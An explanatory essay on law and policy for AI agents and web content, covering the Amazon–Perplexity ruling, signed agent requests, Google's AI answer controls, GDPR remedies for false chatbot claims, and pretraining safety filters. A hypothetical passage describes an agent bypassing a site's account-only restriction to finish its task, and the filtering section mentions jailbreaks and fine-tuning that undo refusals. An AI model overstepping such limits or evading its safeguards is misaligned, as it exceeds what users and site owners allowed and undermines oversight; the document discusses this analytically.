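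At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy, Stockopedia reports. On 4 August the court cancelled the injunction, ruling that Amazon was unlikely to win because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains how the court reached this result. Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions on where to go next. The user's computer then communicates with Amazon. In the Facebook case, by contrast, Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook. The court also read "whoever" in the statute to mean a person,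 and called the assistant "a tool, not a person".

*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) notes that the judges worried Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminals. They also considered Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued, among other things, that the assistant might not choose the best price or product.

The ruling substantially supports the browser argument, but that support depends on where the software runs. If an agent made the same purchase through a browser on its developer's servers, those servers would communicate with Amazon directly, so the developer might be the one accessing Amazon, even though the user had made the same request and given the same permission. Cooley warns that such agents carry more legal risk, as do agents over which the developer has more control. The ruling therefore gives developers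 a reason to run agents on users' computers, where websites also find it hardest to detect them.

It also moves some of the risk to users. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's customers. The court left open contract and tort claims in general, and said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Goldman compares the case to the Cablevision decision, in which the subscriber made the recording by pressing the button. He expects courts to look closely at how much a developer helps, and to treat the developer as the responsible party once it helps too much.

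Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continued before the trial court.

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Amazon now relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon, it could matter a great deal, because the court limited its ruling to the facts before it. No court seems to have ruled on the amended complaint by early December 2026.

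Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, the evening before. Meta had refused Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the assistant couldn't see passwords or payment methods.

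Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair for an app that lists a restaurant's menu and sells its meals, but less convincing for an agent that a customer sends to a shop where they already have an account. That is more like asking a friend to collect an order. Amazon also has a commercial interest in how people shop, and it complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. Some customers may consider that bypass an advantage.

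A contract claim avoids the question of who accessed the computer. Amazon's customers accepted its conditions when they opened their accounts, so Amazon has better evidence of agreement than a newspaper that links to its terms in a footer. But it is harder to hold the AI company to a contract that its users accepted. Amazon could try to show that the company agreed to the conditions itself, or that it induced customers to break them.

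### How an agent can prove its identity

An agent usually identifies itself with a line of text in each request, which any other program can copy. Sites can also check whether a request comes from an IP address on the company's published list, but the list may be out of date, and the check helps little when an agent runs on a user's own computer.

Signed requests are more reliable. Corral and colleagues report that the ChatGPT agent already signs its requests using a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth. The operator creates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other on its own website. Before the agent requests a page, its software writes a short message *m* containing the site's domain, the current time and an expiry time. It uses the private key to compute a signature *s* and sends both with the request:

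*s* = Sign(private key, *m*)

The site then checks the signature with the public key:

Verify(public key, *m*, *s*) = true or false

Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature for a new message. A signature copied from one site won't work on another, because the signed message names the site. A newspaper can therefore be confident that a request signed with OpenAI's key came from software OpenAI controls, unless someone has stolen the key.

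Valid signatures would have settled part of the argument between Cloudflare and Perplexity by showing that the signed requests were Perplexity's. A missing signature wouldn't have shown that the disguised requests came from someone else, because a company can sign some requests and leave others unsigned. A site that refused all unsigned requests would also block its human readers, because ordinary browsers don't sign theirs.

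The signature also doesn't show whether a person asked for the page or what the operator will do with it. An operator could use the same key to sign a fetch for one reader and a crawl for a training set. Separate keys would distinguish the two only if the operator kept its promises about how it uses each one. A shop would need other evidence that a customer had approved a particular purchase and its price.

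Signing requests is harder when an agent runs on the user's computer. If Perplexity put its private key inside every copy of Comet, a user could extract it and sign other traffic in Perplexity's name. Perplexity's servers could sign each request instead, but they would then take part in every visit, and Amazon might use that to argue that Perplexity was accessing its site.

Identification also makes an agent easier to refuse. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and wants to decide whether to admit them, so a developer that expects a refusal has little reason to identify its agent. Signatures will probably spread faster if sites give signed agents something in return, such as access at a limited speed. Signatures would also give more influence to companies that check visitors for many sites. After its test, Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots, which could affect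 Perplexity's access to many websites.

### When an agent ignores a limit its developer accepts

Even if the service argument is accepted and every developer agrees to respect sites' restrictions, agents might still not comply. For example, a user might ask an agent to look up a planning application on a council's website, where a notice restricts the search form to account holders. The agent could fill in the form anyway instead of stopping to tell the user.

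A developer can enforce robots.txt with ordinary software that blocks disallowed requests regardless of the model's output. Many other restrictions, including the notice in this example, depend on the model's judgement, and an agent trained to finish its task may treat them as obstacles. Developers can reduce this risk by enforcing more limits outside the model, such as by requiring a person's approval before the agent submits a form or spends money.

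Such a case would fit neither argument well. A user who asks for a routine task hasn't asked the agent to bypass a restriction, so the agent isn't just carrying out the user's wishes as a browser would. The developer hasn't chosen the action either, although it trained the agent and is in the best position to stop it from happening again. Computer-access law requires intentional access, and another of the judges hearing Perplexity's appeal, John Hinderaker, asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. The Ninth Circuit treated Comet's assistant as a tool, so it didn't have to answer that question. If courts apply the same approach to an agent that gets past a login page without being asked to, they may find that the user accessed the site unintentionally and that the developer didn't access it at all.

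## When refusing AI answers means leaving search

Amazon can block a shopping agent without losing its other customers, but publishers have a harder choice with Google. Googlebot, the crawler behind Google's ordinary search results, also collects pages for its AI answers, so a site that blocks it to stay out of the answers also loses most of its search traffic. Google provides a separate control for training, which lets a site refuse that use without losing search traffic.

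The answers appear mainly in AI Overviews, summaries that Google usually places above the search results, and in AI Mode, a conversational version of search. Google tells site owners that both retrieve pages from the ordinary search index. The model may also run related searches, so someone who asks how to fix a weedy lawn may get an answer based on pages about herbicides.

### What Google's controls cover

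| Control | What it keeps content out of | Cost in ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| Google-Extended, in robots.txt | Training of Gemini models, and grounding in the Gemini apps and Vertex AI, a service for developers | None |
| Search generative AI control | AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles | None, according to Google |
| `nosnippet`, a tag in the page | AI Overviews | The link appears without its snippet |
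| `noindex`, a tag in the page | All of Google Search, including its AI features | The page disappears |

Google-Extended covers training of the models that write AI Overviews, but it has never covered the Overviews themselves. A newspaper could refuse to let Gemini train on "Snow Fall" and still find the article summarised above its own link. Until June 2026, the mildest way to prevent this was the `nosnippet` tag. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* points out that this tag also removes the text that helps people decide whether to click. Sites can limit the snippet's length instead, but a shorter snippet also gives searchers less information.

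On 3 June 2026, Google announced a more precise control in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. The control is a setting in Search Console, the dashboard where owners manage how their sites appear in Google. Every site is included in the AI features unless its owner changes the setting. According to Google's help page *Search generative AI control*, these features can't link to an excluded site or use its pages to write answers, and opting out doesn't affect the site's ranking elsewhere. An owner can exclude one section of a site by registering it separately, but Google doesn't yet offer a control for single pages. Google first offered the setting to some UK sites, and by August some US accounts had it too.

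The effect of exclusion is harder to predict than the table suggests, because Google sometimes puts ordinary search features inside AI ones. NewzDash, which sells tracking data to publishers, looked at US results for trending news that included Top Stories, a row of news links. The row was inside an AI Overview in 15.5% of them. Search Engine Journal reports that NewzDash's founder expects excluded sites to lose those places. Google hasn't confirmed this, and NewzDash hasn't published its sample size.

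Refusing AI answers generally takes effect within days, but a refusal of training applies only to future training. Google told the UK's competition regulator that it couldn't feasibly remove content from models already trained on it, according to PPC Land.

### How many clicks the answers take

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the effect of AI Overviews with a randomised experiment. In early 2026, they had 1,065 US desktop Chrome users run a browser extension for two weeks. For 396 of them, Google looked the same as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the links up to fill the gap. It sent the other 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. More than 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

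The April draft found that overviews cut clicks to outside websites by 38%. A June revision, described by PPC Land, put the figure at 39.8%. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it clicked through to outside websites 0.37 times per search, compared with 0.62 for people from whom the extension hid it. Searches led to no outside website 73% of the time with the overview and 54% without it. The two groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no overview, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. Clicks on ads didn't change.

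The 39.8% drop applies only to searches with an overview, about 41% of the total. People who saw Google as usual averaged 0.53 outside clicks per search across all their searches. Without overviews they would have made about 0.10 more (41% of the difference between 0.62 and 0.37), so the overall loss was roughly 16%. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey that found a loss of the same order of magnitude, with publishers' visits from Google falling by a median of 10% in a year. The loss will grow if Google shows overviews on more searches.

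Earlier studies compared searches that happened to have an overview with searches that didn't. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), for example, found that people clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. Agarwal and Sen's data suggest that little of this gap arises because overviews appear on questions that are easy to answer without a click. In their April draft, people whose overviews were hidden clicked almost as often on searches that would have shown one (0.61 clicks per search) as on other searches (0.66).

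The experiment didn't cover phones or other countries, and it measured clicks, not revenue. Its result for AI Mode, 0.36 outside clicks per search, is less reliable because many people in that group dropped out or found ways around AI Mode.

Google says that people are more satisfied with AI search and search more often, and that its AI features include prominent links. Its head of search products, Liz Reid, has described clicks from AI Overviews as "higher-quality". A Pew Research Center study found that people click about half as often when a summary appears. Google dismissed the study, saying it had a "flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

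That criticism doesn't apply to Agarwal and Sen's randomised comparison of people's own searches, which found no increase in searching and no difference in satisfaction. Visitors who had seen overviews didn't stay longer on the sites they opened and were no less likely to leave at once, which makes Google's claim about better clicks harder to defend than its claim about search volume. Google could still be right about volume in the long run, because people may take more than two weeks to start asking new kinds of questions.

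The experiment doesn't show that a publisher could recover its readers by opting out, because Agarwal and Sen removed the whole overview and a publisher can remove only its own pages from it. If ten newspapers cover a flood and one opts out, Google can summarise the other nine, and the summary still appears above the tenth newspaper's link. That newspaper also loses any clicks on its citations in the overview, though Agarwal and Sen found that such citations produced only about 8% of all clicks. Opting out makes most sense for a publisher with exclusive material. It would also work if most publishers did it, but competitors who agree to refuse together may break competition law themselves.

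### What crawl-to-referral ratios show

Publishers also compare how many pages a company collects with how many visitors it sends back. In their case against OpenAI, they cite figures from Cloudflare's chief executive that Google collected two pages for every visitor it sent in 2015 and 18 by June 2025, when OpenAI collected 1,500. PPC Land reports that OpenAI collected 1,091 pages per visitor in mid-2025 by Cloudflare's own figures, and that a dashboard Cloudflare opened in July 2026 showed ratios from 118 to nearly 50,000 pages per visitor.

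These ratios are a poor measure of lost readers. If Google collects 18,000 pages from a site and sends it 1,000 visitors, the ratio is 18. It rises to 36 if half the visitors stop coming, but also if Google crawls twice as often. A company's overall ratio may also combine search crawls with training crawls, which aren't meant to produce visits. Some visits from apps don't show where the visitor came from, so the count of referrals can be too low. A low ratio also doesn't prove that a company makes little use of a site's content, because one saved page can supply thousands of answers.

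The ratios are more useful to a site deciding which crawlers to block. A site loses few visitors, at least for now, if it blocks a crawler with a ratio in the thousands, but many if it blocks Googlebot. That loss is why publishers have turned to competition law against Google in particular.

### Competition cases against Google

The UK has gone furthest. In October 2025 its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the regulator impose rules on the company. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), issued on 3 June, requires Google to let publishers stop it from using content collected for search for training or grounding, inside or outside search. Google may not demote sites that do so or display them differently in ordinary results. It must also take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately in its AI answers.

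The CMA's first proposal did not cover fine-tuning of the models behind the search features. Publishers objected that Google could get round a refusal of grounding by fine-tuning a model on the same articles, and the final version covers fine-tuning. Many publishers also wanted separate controls for training, fine-tuning and grounding so that they could bargain over each use, but the CMA wasn't convinced that these were needed. It also considered separate crawlers for search and AI, but settled on controls over how Google uses what a single crawler collects.

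The main duties took effect on 3 December 2026, and page-level controls must follow by 3 March 2027. Google must now also report clicks from AI Overviews for UK users, as Dobler (2026) notes in *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen*. The reports Google launched in June showed only how often a site appeared in AI features (impressions). With click figures, publishers can see how many clicks they would give up by leaving the answers, but not how many people would have visited if there had been no answer.

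The CMA expects the opt-out to strengthen publishers' position in negotiations with Google. That seems right for publishers whose material Google can't easily replace, but doubtful for the rest. The academics Spencer Cohen and Todd Davies argue that an opt-out won't protect publishers' business models. The competition lawyer Tim Cowen, whom Stronach quotes in *Study*, objects that the rules provide no mechanism for payment.

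The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 9 December 2025 into whether Google broke EU competition rules by using content from publishers and YouTube for AI without appropriate payment or a workable way to refuse. Google's new control may address the complaint about refusal where it is available, but not the complaint about payment.

In the US, Penske Media, the publisher of *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google on 12 September 2025, alleging that Google coerces publishers into supplying content for AI while reducing the visits they depend on. In a 12 February 2026 filing, Penske argued that Google had broken the exchange of content for traffic that sustained the open web. According to PPC Land's account of the revised click study, the Commission and US courts were still considering these questions in the summer of 2026.

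*The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries* (Diab, 2026) mentions two antitrust suits which allege that Google in effect makes publishers supply content for AI Overviews if they want to be visible in search. Unlike a copyright claim, an antitrust claim doesn't require the publisher to show that an answer copied its wording. An overview that takes only facts from an article may be lawful under copyright and still be part of an abuse of market power. But the publisher has to prove that Google has such power and used it unlawfully, and Agarwal and Sen stress that their experiment doesn't establish this. The new control weakens any claim that Google is still forcing publishers to take part, but it doesn't undo losses from the two years before it existed.

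### Paying for training and paying for answers

Licences for training usually set a price in advance. In November 2024, for example, the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 per book for a three-year training licence. This was half of a $5,000 fee from a technology company, which news reports identified as Microsoft. The fee doesn't depend on how many questions the resulting model answers or whether the book improves it.

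Payment schemes for retrieval more often charge by use. Cloudflare began testing "pay per crawl" in July 2025. A site owner sets a price per request, and a crawler whose operator hasn't agreed to pay gets a "payment required" error instead of the page. Really Simple Licensing, a format for attaching licence terms to web pages, also lets site owners ask for payment each time a model uses their content in an answer.

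In August 2025, Perplexity announced a different arrangement, a $5-a-month subscription called Comet Plus, and said it would pass 80% of the revenue to participating publishers. Each publisher's share depends on visits by people, citations in answers and use by agents. Diab thinks sharing revenue undermines Perplexity's claim to fair use, though the payments may buy more than permission to copy.

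Metering suits retrieval because a system has to request a page or look it up in an index each time it uses it, and those uses can be counted. After training, nobody can reliably tell which answers draw on a particular article. A developer could still pay royalties from its revenue in proportion to the number of words each publisher supplied, but that would measure how much text a publisher contributed, not how much the text was used. Publishers also have good reason to ask for payment upfront, since they can't remove their text from a trained model if the developer stops paying.

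Each way of metering retrieval has a flaw. Payment per crawl undercounts use when a company saves a page and draws on it for many answers. It also charges the same whether one person reads the page once or the page goes into a training set. Payment per citation omits pages that shaped an answer without appearing in it. Payment per answer comes closest to actual use, but publishers have to trust the provider's logs.

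Small payments may also cover little of the cost of journalism. PPC Land reports that The New York Times spends close to $2 billion a year to produce about half a million works, or roughly $4,000 each. At a hypothetical one cent per request, AI systems would have to request an average work 400,000 times to cover its cost. Few works are likely to be requested that often, so such fees could supplement subscriptions and advertising but not replace them.

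Agarwal and Sen warn that large publishers may be able to negotiate licences while small ones lack the bargaining power. Automatic schemes like Cloudflare's lower the cost of making a deal, but a local newspaper still earns nothing if AI companies refuse its price and use another site. A newspaper that breaks a story can also lose out when an AI answer cites someone else's rewrite of it. People who post on forums are in a weaker position, because Reddit can license their posts to Google and the licence itself gives them no share.

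## Personal data: correcting and erasing what a model learned or looked up

Someone named in a news article or forum post rarely owns the text and can't edit the site's robots.txt file, so copyright and site preferences are little help when an AI system makes a false statement about that person. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU rights over their personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Those rights work much better for records that somebody can find and change than for a model's weights.

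Suppose a letting agent in Utrecht asks a chatbot about a prospective tenant, a bookkeeper called Eva Smit. The chatbot replies that she went to prison in 2019 for stealing from an employer, but she has no criminal record. The model may have produced the claim from its weights, without searching. It may have read a web page that contains the false claim. Or it may have read an accurate page about another Eva Smit and attributed that woman's conviction to the bookkeeper.

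Eva can often narrow this down by asking the question several times with web search on and several times with it off. If the claim appears only with search on, a page probably contributed, and the citations may show which one.

### Four rights

Eva can exercise her rights against the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process her data. For a chatbot's answers, the controller is normally the provider. The GDPR requires controllers to keep personal data accurate, and it gives Eva rights of access (Article 15), correction (Article 16), erasure (Article 17) and objection (Article 21). Developers often rely on their "legitimate interests" as the legal ground for training. When they do, Eva can object, and the developer must stop using her data unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

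| Right | If the claim comes from the weights | If it comes from a retrieved page |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The provider can search its training data for an identifier, but can't list what the model learned about her | The provider can identify the page and search its index |
| Correction | The weights have no entry to edit | The publisher can correct the page, and the provider can then refresh its copy |
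| Erasure | The provider can delete documents from a dataset, but the trained model stays the same | The provider can delete its copy, but the page stays online |
| Objection | Her data can stay out of future training | The provider can stop using the page in answers about her |

Eva should win if the provider argues that an invented conviction isn't personal data because, like a character in a novel, it isn't about her. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, suggests that whether it counts as personal data depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The letting agent asked about a real person and got an answer presented as fact.

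### Does the model itself hold her data?

It is harder to say whether Eva has rights over the model's weights as well as the answer. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model stores no personal data, so people's rights cover only the system's inputs and outputs. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, declined to adopt that as a general rule. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal it.

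Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood both that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data and that queries would produce such data, even by accident. Regulators judge this case by case, considering every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model built to answer questions about particular people from its training data never counts as anonymous. A general chatbot that can give a politician's birthday without searching probably wouldn't either.

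The tests protect people whose data the developer used in training. If Eva's name appeared in the training data, a false answer about her would count against the developer, because the EDPB accepts that data obtained from a model may be inaccurate. If her name did not appear there and the model made up a past for her, the tests wouldn't cover her. She would still have rights over the answer, because the GDPR applies to personal data that a system processes in use, even when the model itself is anonymous.

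A regulator that finds that a developer trained a model unlawfully can order it to erase part of the dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself, but the order must be proportionate. Ordering the deletion of a model with millions of users because of one bookkeeper's data would almost certainly be disproportionate.

In July 2026 the board adopted two more sets of guidelines. According to Iceland's Data Protection Authority's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026), the test in the anonymisation guidelines is whether anyone can single out a record, link it to other data or infer something about a person. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft, covers only data that private companies scrape for training. It extends the duty of accuracy to the finished model, so a developer should try to reduce false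 output as well as false input. It also suggests an opt-out list that people can join before collection starts.

The draft doesn't cover pages that a chatbot or agent retrieves. It mentions search only as a risk, because a model connected to a web search tool might identify people who meant to write anonymously. It also concedes that personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes this admission but complains that the board doesn't always adjust its requirements to match. The criticism is fair where a requirement assumes that developers can delete learned data on request. But the board does adjust for sensitive data such as health records, asking developers to filter it from the model's output at once and to consider removing it from the weights in the longer term.

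### If the claim comes from the weights

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) shows how little an access request may reveal. In June 2023 someone asked OpenAI for all the personal data about them that it had used in training, and later complained to the Dutch regulator, which passed the case to Ireland. OpenAI replied that it had no index of its training data by person, but that it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, and had found no instance of the complainant's. It promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs. The complainant didn't answer the regulator's final letter, and the case closed almost two years after the request.

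A search like that would probably miss Eva. A sentence about her might give her name but not her email address, and a search for her name would also find every other Eva Smit. The draft scraping guidelines point out that a controller that can't identify someone in its data need not comply with requests for access, correction or erasure unless the person supplies information that allows it to identify them. This exemption doesn't cover the right to object.

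The best-known complaint of this kind concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, he received a ChatGPT response falsely stating that he had killed two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The response also included his full name and details resembling his real life. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model to stop it producing such errors. The case moved to Ireland, where it was still open in October 2026.

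ChatGPT no longer repeats the story. Heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that noyb attributes this to the chatbot's web search, which now gives the model real pages about Holmen. If so, retrieval has hidden the error without removing it, and the story could return when search is off or finds nothing. Search gives less protection to a private person like Eva, because the web may contain hardly anything about her.

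OpenAI could try to fix the model itself in several ways. The most reliable is to retrain it from scratch without the offending documents. This is far too expensive for single requests, so in practice people wait for the next model. Retraining also works only if a document caused the error; if the model invented Eva's conviction, there is no document to remove.

Unlearning means adjusting the weights of an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The simplest method reverses ordinary training for the text to be forgotten and continues it for everything else:

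*w* ← *w* − η · ∂(*L*<sub>keep</sub> − λ*L*<sub>forget</sub>)/∂*w*

Here *L*<sub>keep</sub> is the model's prediction error on text it should still handle well, *L*<sub>forget</sub> is its error on the text to remove, and λ sets how strongly to forget. Each step makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. If λ is too small, the model retains the information. If it is too large, the model gets worse at everything, because the same weights serve many purposes.

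In *TOFU* (2024), Maini and colleagues tested this on something close to Eva's problem. They invented 200 authors, trained models on 20 questions and answers about each, then tried to make the models forget some of them. None of the standard methods they tried made a model behave like one that had never seen those authors. In *MUSE* (2024), Shi and colleagues compared eight methods and found that most reduced what a model could recite but damaged its general ability. The methods also worked poorly when requests came one after another, as they would for a provider with thousands of complainants.

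Unlearned information can also come back. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of storing unlearned models' weights less precisely, a routine way to make models cheaper to run. With unlearning methods designed to preserve general ability, the models retained on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before this compression and 83% after it. The methods had apparently changed the weights so little that rounding undid much of the change. Newer methods may do better, but in July 2026 the EDPB still treated guaranteed deletion as a future possibility.

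Providers therefore mostly use output blocks, filters that stop certain requests or answers. When noyb complained in April 2024 about a public figure's wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date but could block certain prompts. The complaint, listed in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, was still pending in Ireland in late 2025.

Blocks work quickly but crudely. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to print certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who ChatGPT had falsely said was convicted in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. A block on "Eva Smit" would stop the false story, but it would also block true answers about her and about everyone who shares her name. A narrower block on her name together with words such as "theft" would stop fewer true answers, but it could miss the false story if the model wrote "embezzlement"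 instead.

### If the claim comes from a page

If a blog post contains the false claim, Eva can ask its publisher to correct or remove it. If the publisher refuses or can't be found, EU law may still entitle her to have search engines remove the post from results for her name. In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed official notices that Mario Costeja González's property was up for auction to pay his debts. Years later, a Google search for his name still led to them. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Google Spain* (2014) that a search engine is a controller in its own right and must remove links from the results for a person's name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, unless the public's interest in finding it outweighs the person's rights. The newspaper could keep its pages online, and searches on other terms could still lead to them.

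For false information, the court added a standard of proof in 2022. The person must give the search engine evidence that a significant part of the content is manifestly inaccurate, but doesn't need a court judgment first. The search engine doesn't have to investigate for itself. Eva could send an official certificate showing that she has no criminal record.

The reasons behind *Google Spain* apply at least as strongly to a chatbot. The court worried that searching for a name gives anyone a structured overview of a person's life that they could hardly have assembled otherwise. A chatbot goes further than a list of links by writing that profile out. Suppressing the chatbot's claim also restricts the public's access to information less than delisting does, because people can still find the source page through an ordinary search.

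The rule needs changes to work for AI answers, though. Delisting depends on the name in the user's query, but an AI system writes many of its own queries. If the letting agent uploads three applications and asks which tenant is the safest choice, the system may search for Eva's name even if he never types it. A provider would have to apply the removal to those searches too. The system might also find the post when a user asks about thefts by bookkeepers, and then name her in its answer. *Google Spain* would not cover that result in ordinary search, but here the provider itself would be publishing the accusation.

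Removing a page from an index also doesn't stop an AI agent from reaching it through a link on another site. To prevent this, the provider would have to block the page's address when the agent requests it, or check the finished answer. The GDPR requires a controller that corrects or erases data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A provider that knows which account received the answer about Eva could send the letting agent a correction. No search engine has had to do this for people who clicked on a link.

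### If the model combined true facts wrongly

Delisting is the wrong remedy if the page is accurate and concerns the other Eva Smit, because removing it from all searches for the name would hide true information about one woman to prevent a mistake about another. Eva can't complain to the publisher either, because the page contains nothing false. heise online mentions a similar mistake, in which a chatbot presented a court reporter as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered.

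LG München I (2026), the regional court that had ruled on ChatGPT and song lyrics, considered such a mistake on 28 May 2026. Google's autocomplete had suggested combining the name of a shop run by two related publishing companies with the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and accused the companies of dubious business practices and subscription traps. It had confused them with other firms. Its first source was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publishers, and none of the linked pages connected them with those firms.

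The publishers complained on 2 February. Google directed them to an online form and three weeks later asked for more information. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publishers with the dubious company, which is close to the correction Eva would want.

The court nevertheless granted most of the injunction, since Google had given no binding undertaking and its system might repeat the claims. It held that the overview was Google's own statement, in its own words and structure. The links beside it didn't excuse Google, the court found, because readers had no reason to check an answer that seemed complete. The court also reasoned that if Google were liable only for obvious violations, there would be a gap in victims' protection, because they can't sue websites that never made the claim. Google could compare its overview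 with the pages behind it without contacting anyone, so it had to make that comparison at least after a complaint.

This duty suits Eva's case better than delisting does. She would report the answer, and the provider would check whether its source concerned her. The GDPR played no part in the Munich decision because the claimants were companies, but Eva could rely on both the GDPR and national law protecting her reputation.

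The ruling may not last. Google said it would appeal, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) contrasts the ruling with a Berlin decision four days later, which treated AI search summaries as information from third parties and rejected trademark and unfair competition claims against the search engine. The law firm finds Berlin's approach more realistic. That approach is reasonable when a summary faithfully reports its sources, but not when no source made the claim. A harder case is an overview that accurately repeats a false blog post. The Munich court would probably hold Google responsible there too, since it held that Google had adopted claims by rewording them, even those that might have come from customer reviews.

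### Few final decisions

European regulators have not yet made a lasting decision on what a provider must do about a false answer. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for several GDPR violations involving ChatGPT. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) recounts that a court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025. The court annulled it on 18 March 2026. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* reports that the judgment rested almost entirely on a procedural point, so it offers little guidance on accuracy or erasure.

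The US has no general equivalent of these rights, and people there have mostly sued for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it, and OpenAI had warned users about errors. If the letting agent had turned Eva down because of what he read, her case would be stronger than Walters's on the first point, because the agent would have believed it.

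In July 2026, Google failed to win dismissal of a similar suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). As a public figure, Starbuck must prove actual malice, meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility that they were. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's attempt to use the chatbot's own alleged statements about Google as proof. Those statements are weak evidence, since the chatbot may have invented them too. A private person usually has to prove only negligence, and a provider's failure to act on a clear complaint could help to prove it.

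## Safety filtering: knowledge removed from training and supplied later

Developers who want to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model have the same problem as Eva Smit, because unlearning methods often hide information without removing it. Some developers therefore use a pretraining filter, which removes chosen documents or passages from the data before training begins. The filter usually targets information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Experiments since 2025 show that filtering can leave a gap in a model's knowledge that takes considerable effort to fill through further training. But the model can still use the missing information when someone puts it in the context.

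### Why filter before training

Developers add most safeguards after pretraining. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and many also run separate programs that check requests and answers. Neither step removes knowledge from the model's weights, and users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Fine-tuning can also undo refusals, sometimes by accident.

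These weaknesses matter most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. People who run such a model on their own computers can leave out the checks and train away the refusals, and the developer can't recall the copies. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, argues that suppressing knowledge after training can plausibly work only when people use the model through services its developer monitors. Filtering the training data should protect every copy, because nobody can extract knowledge that the weights never contained.

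### Filtering whole documents

The paper behind that post, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), gives the most detailed public test of the idea. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data.

Their filter has two stages. First, software searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which the team built by having a language model extract keywords from papers on risky areas of biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training set. Second, a classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, scores how likely each remaining document is to contain hazardous material.

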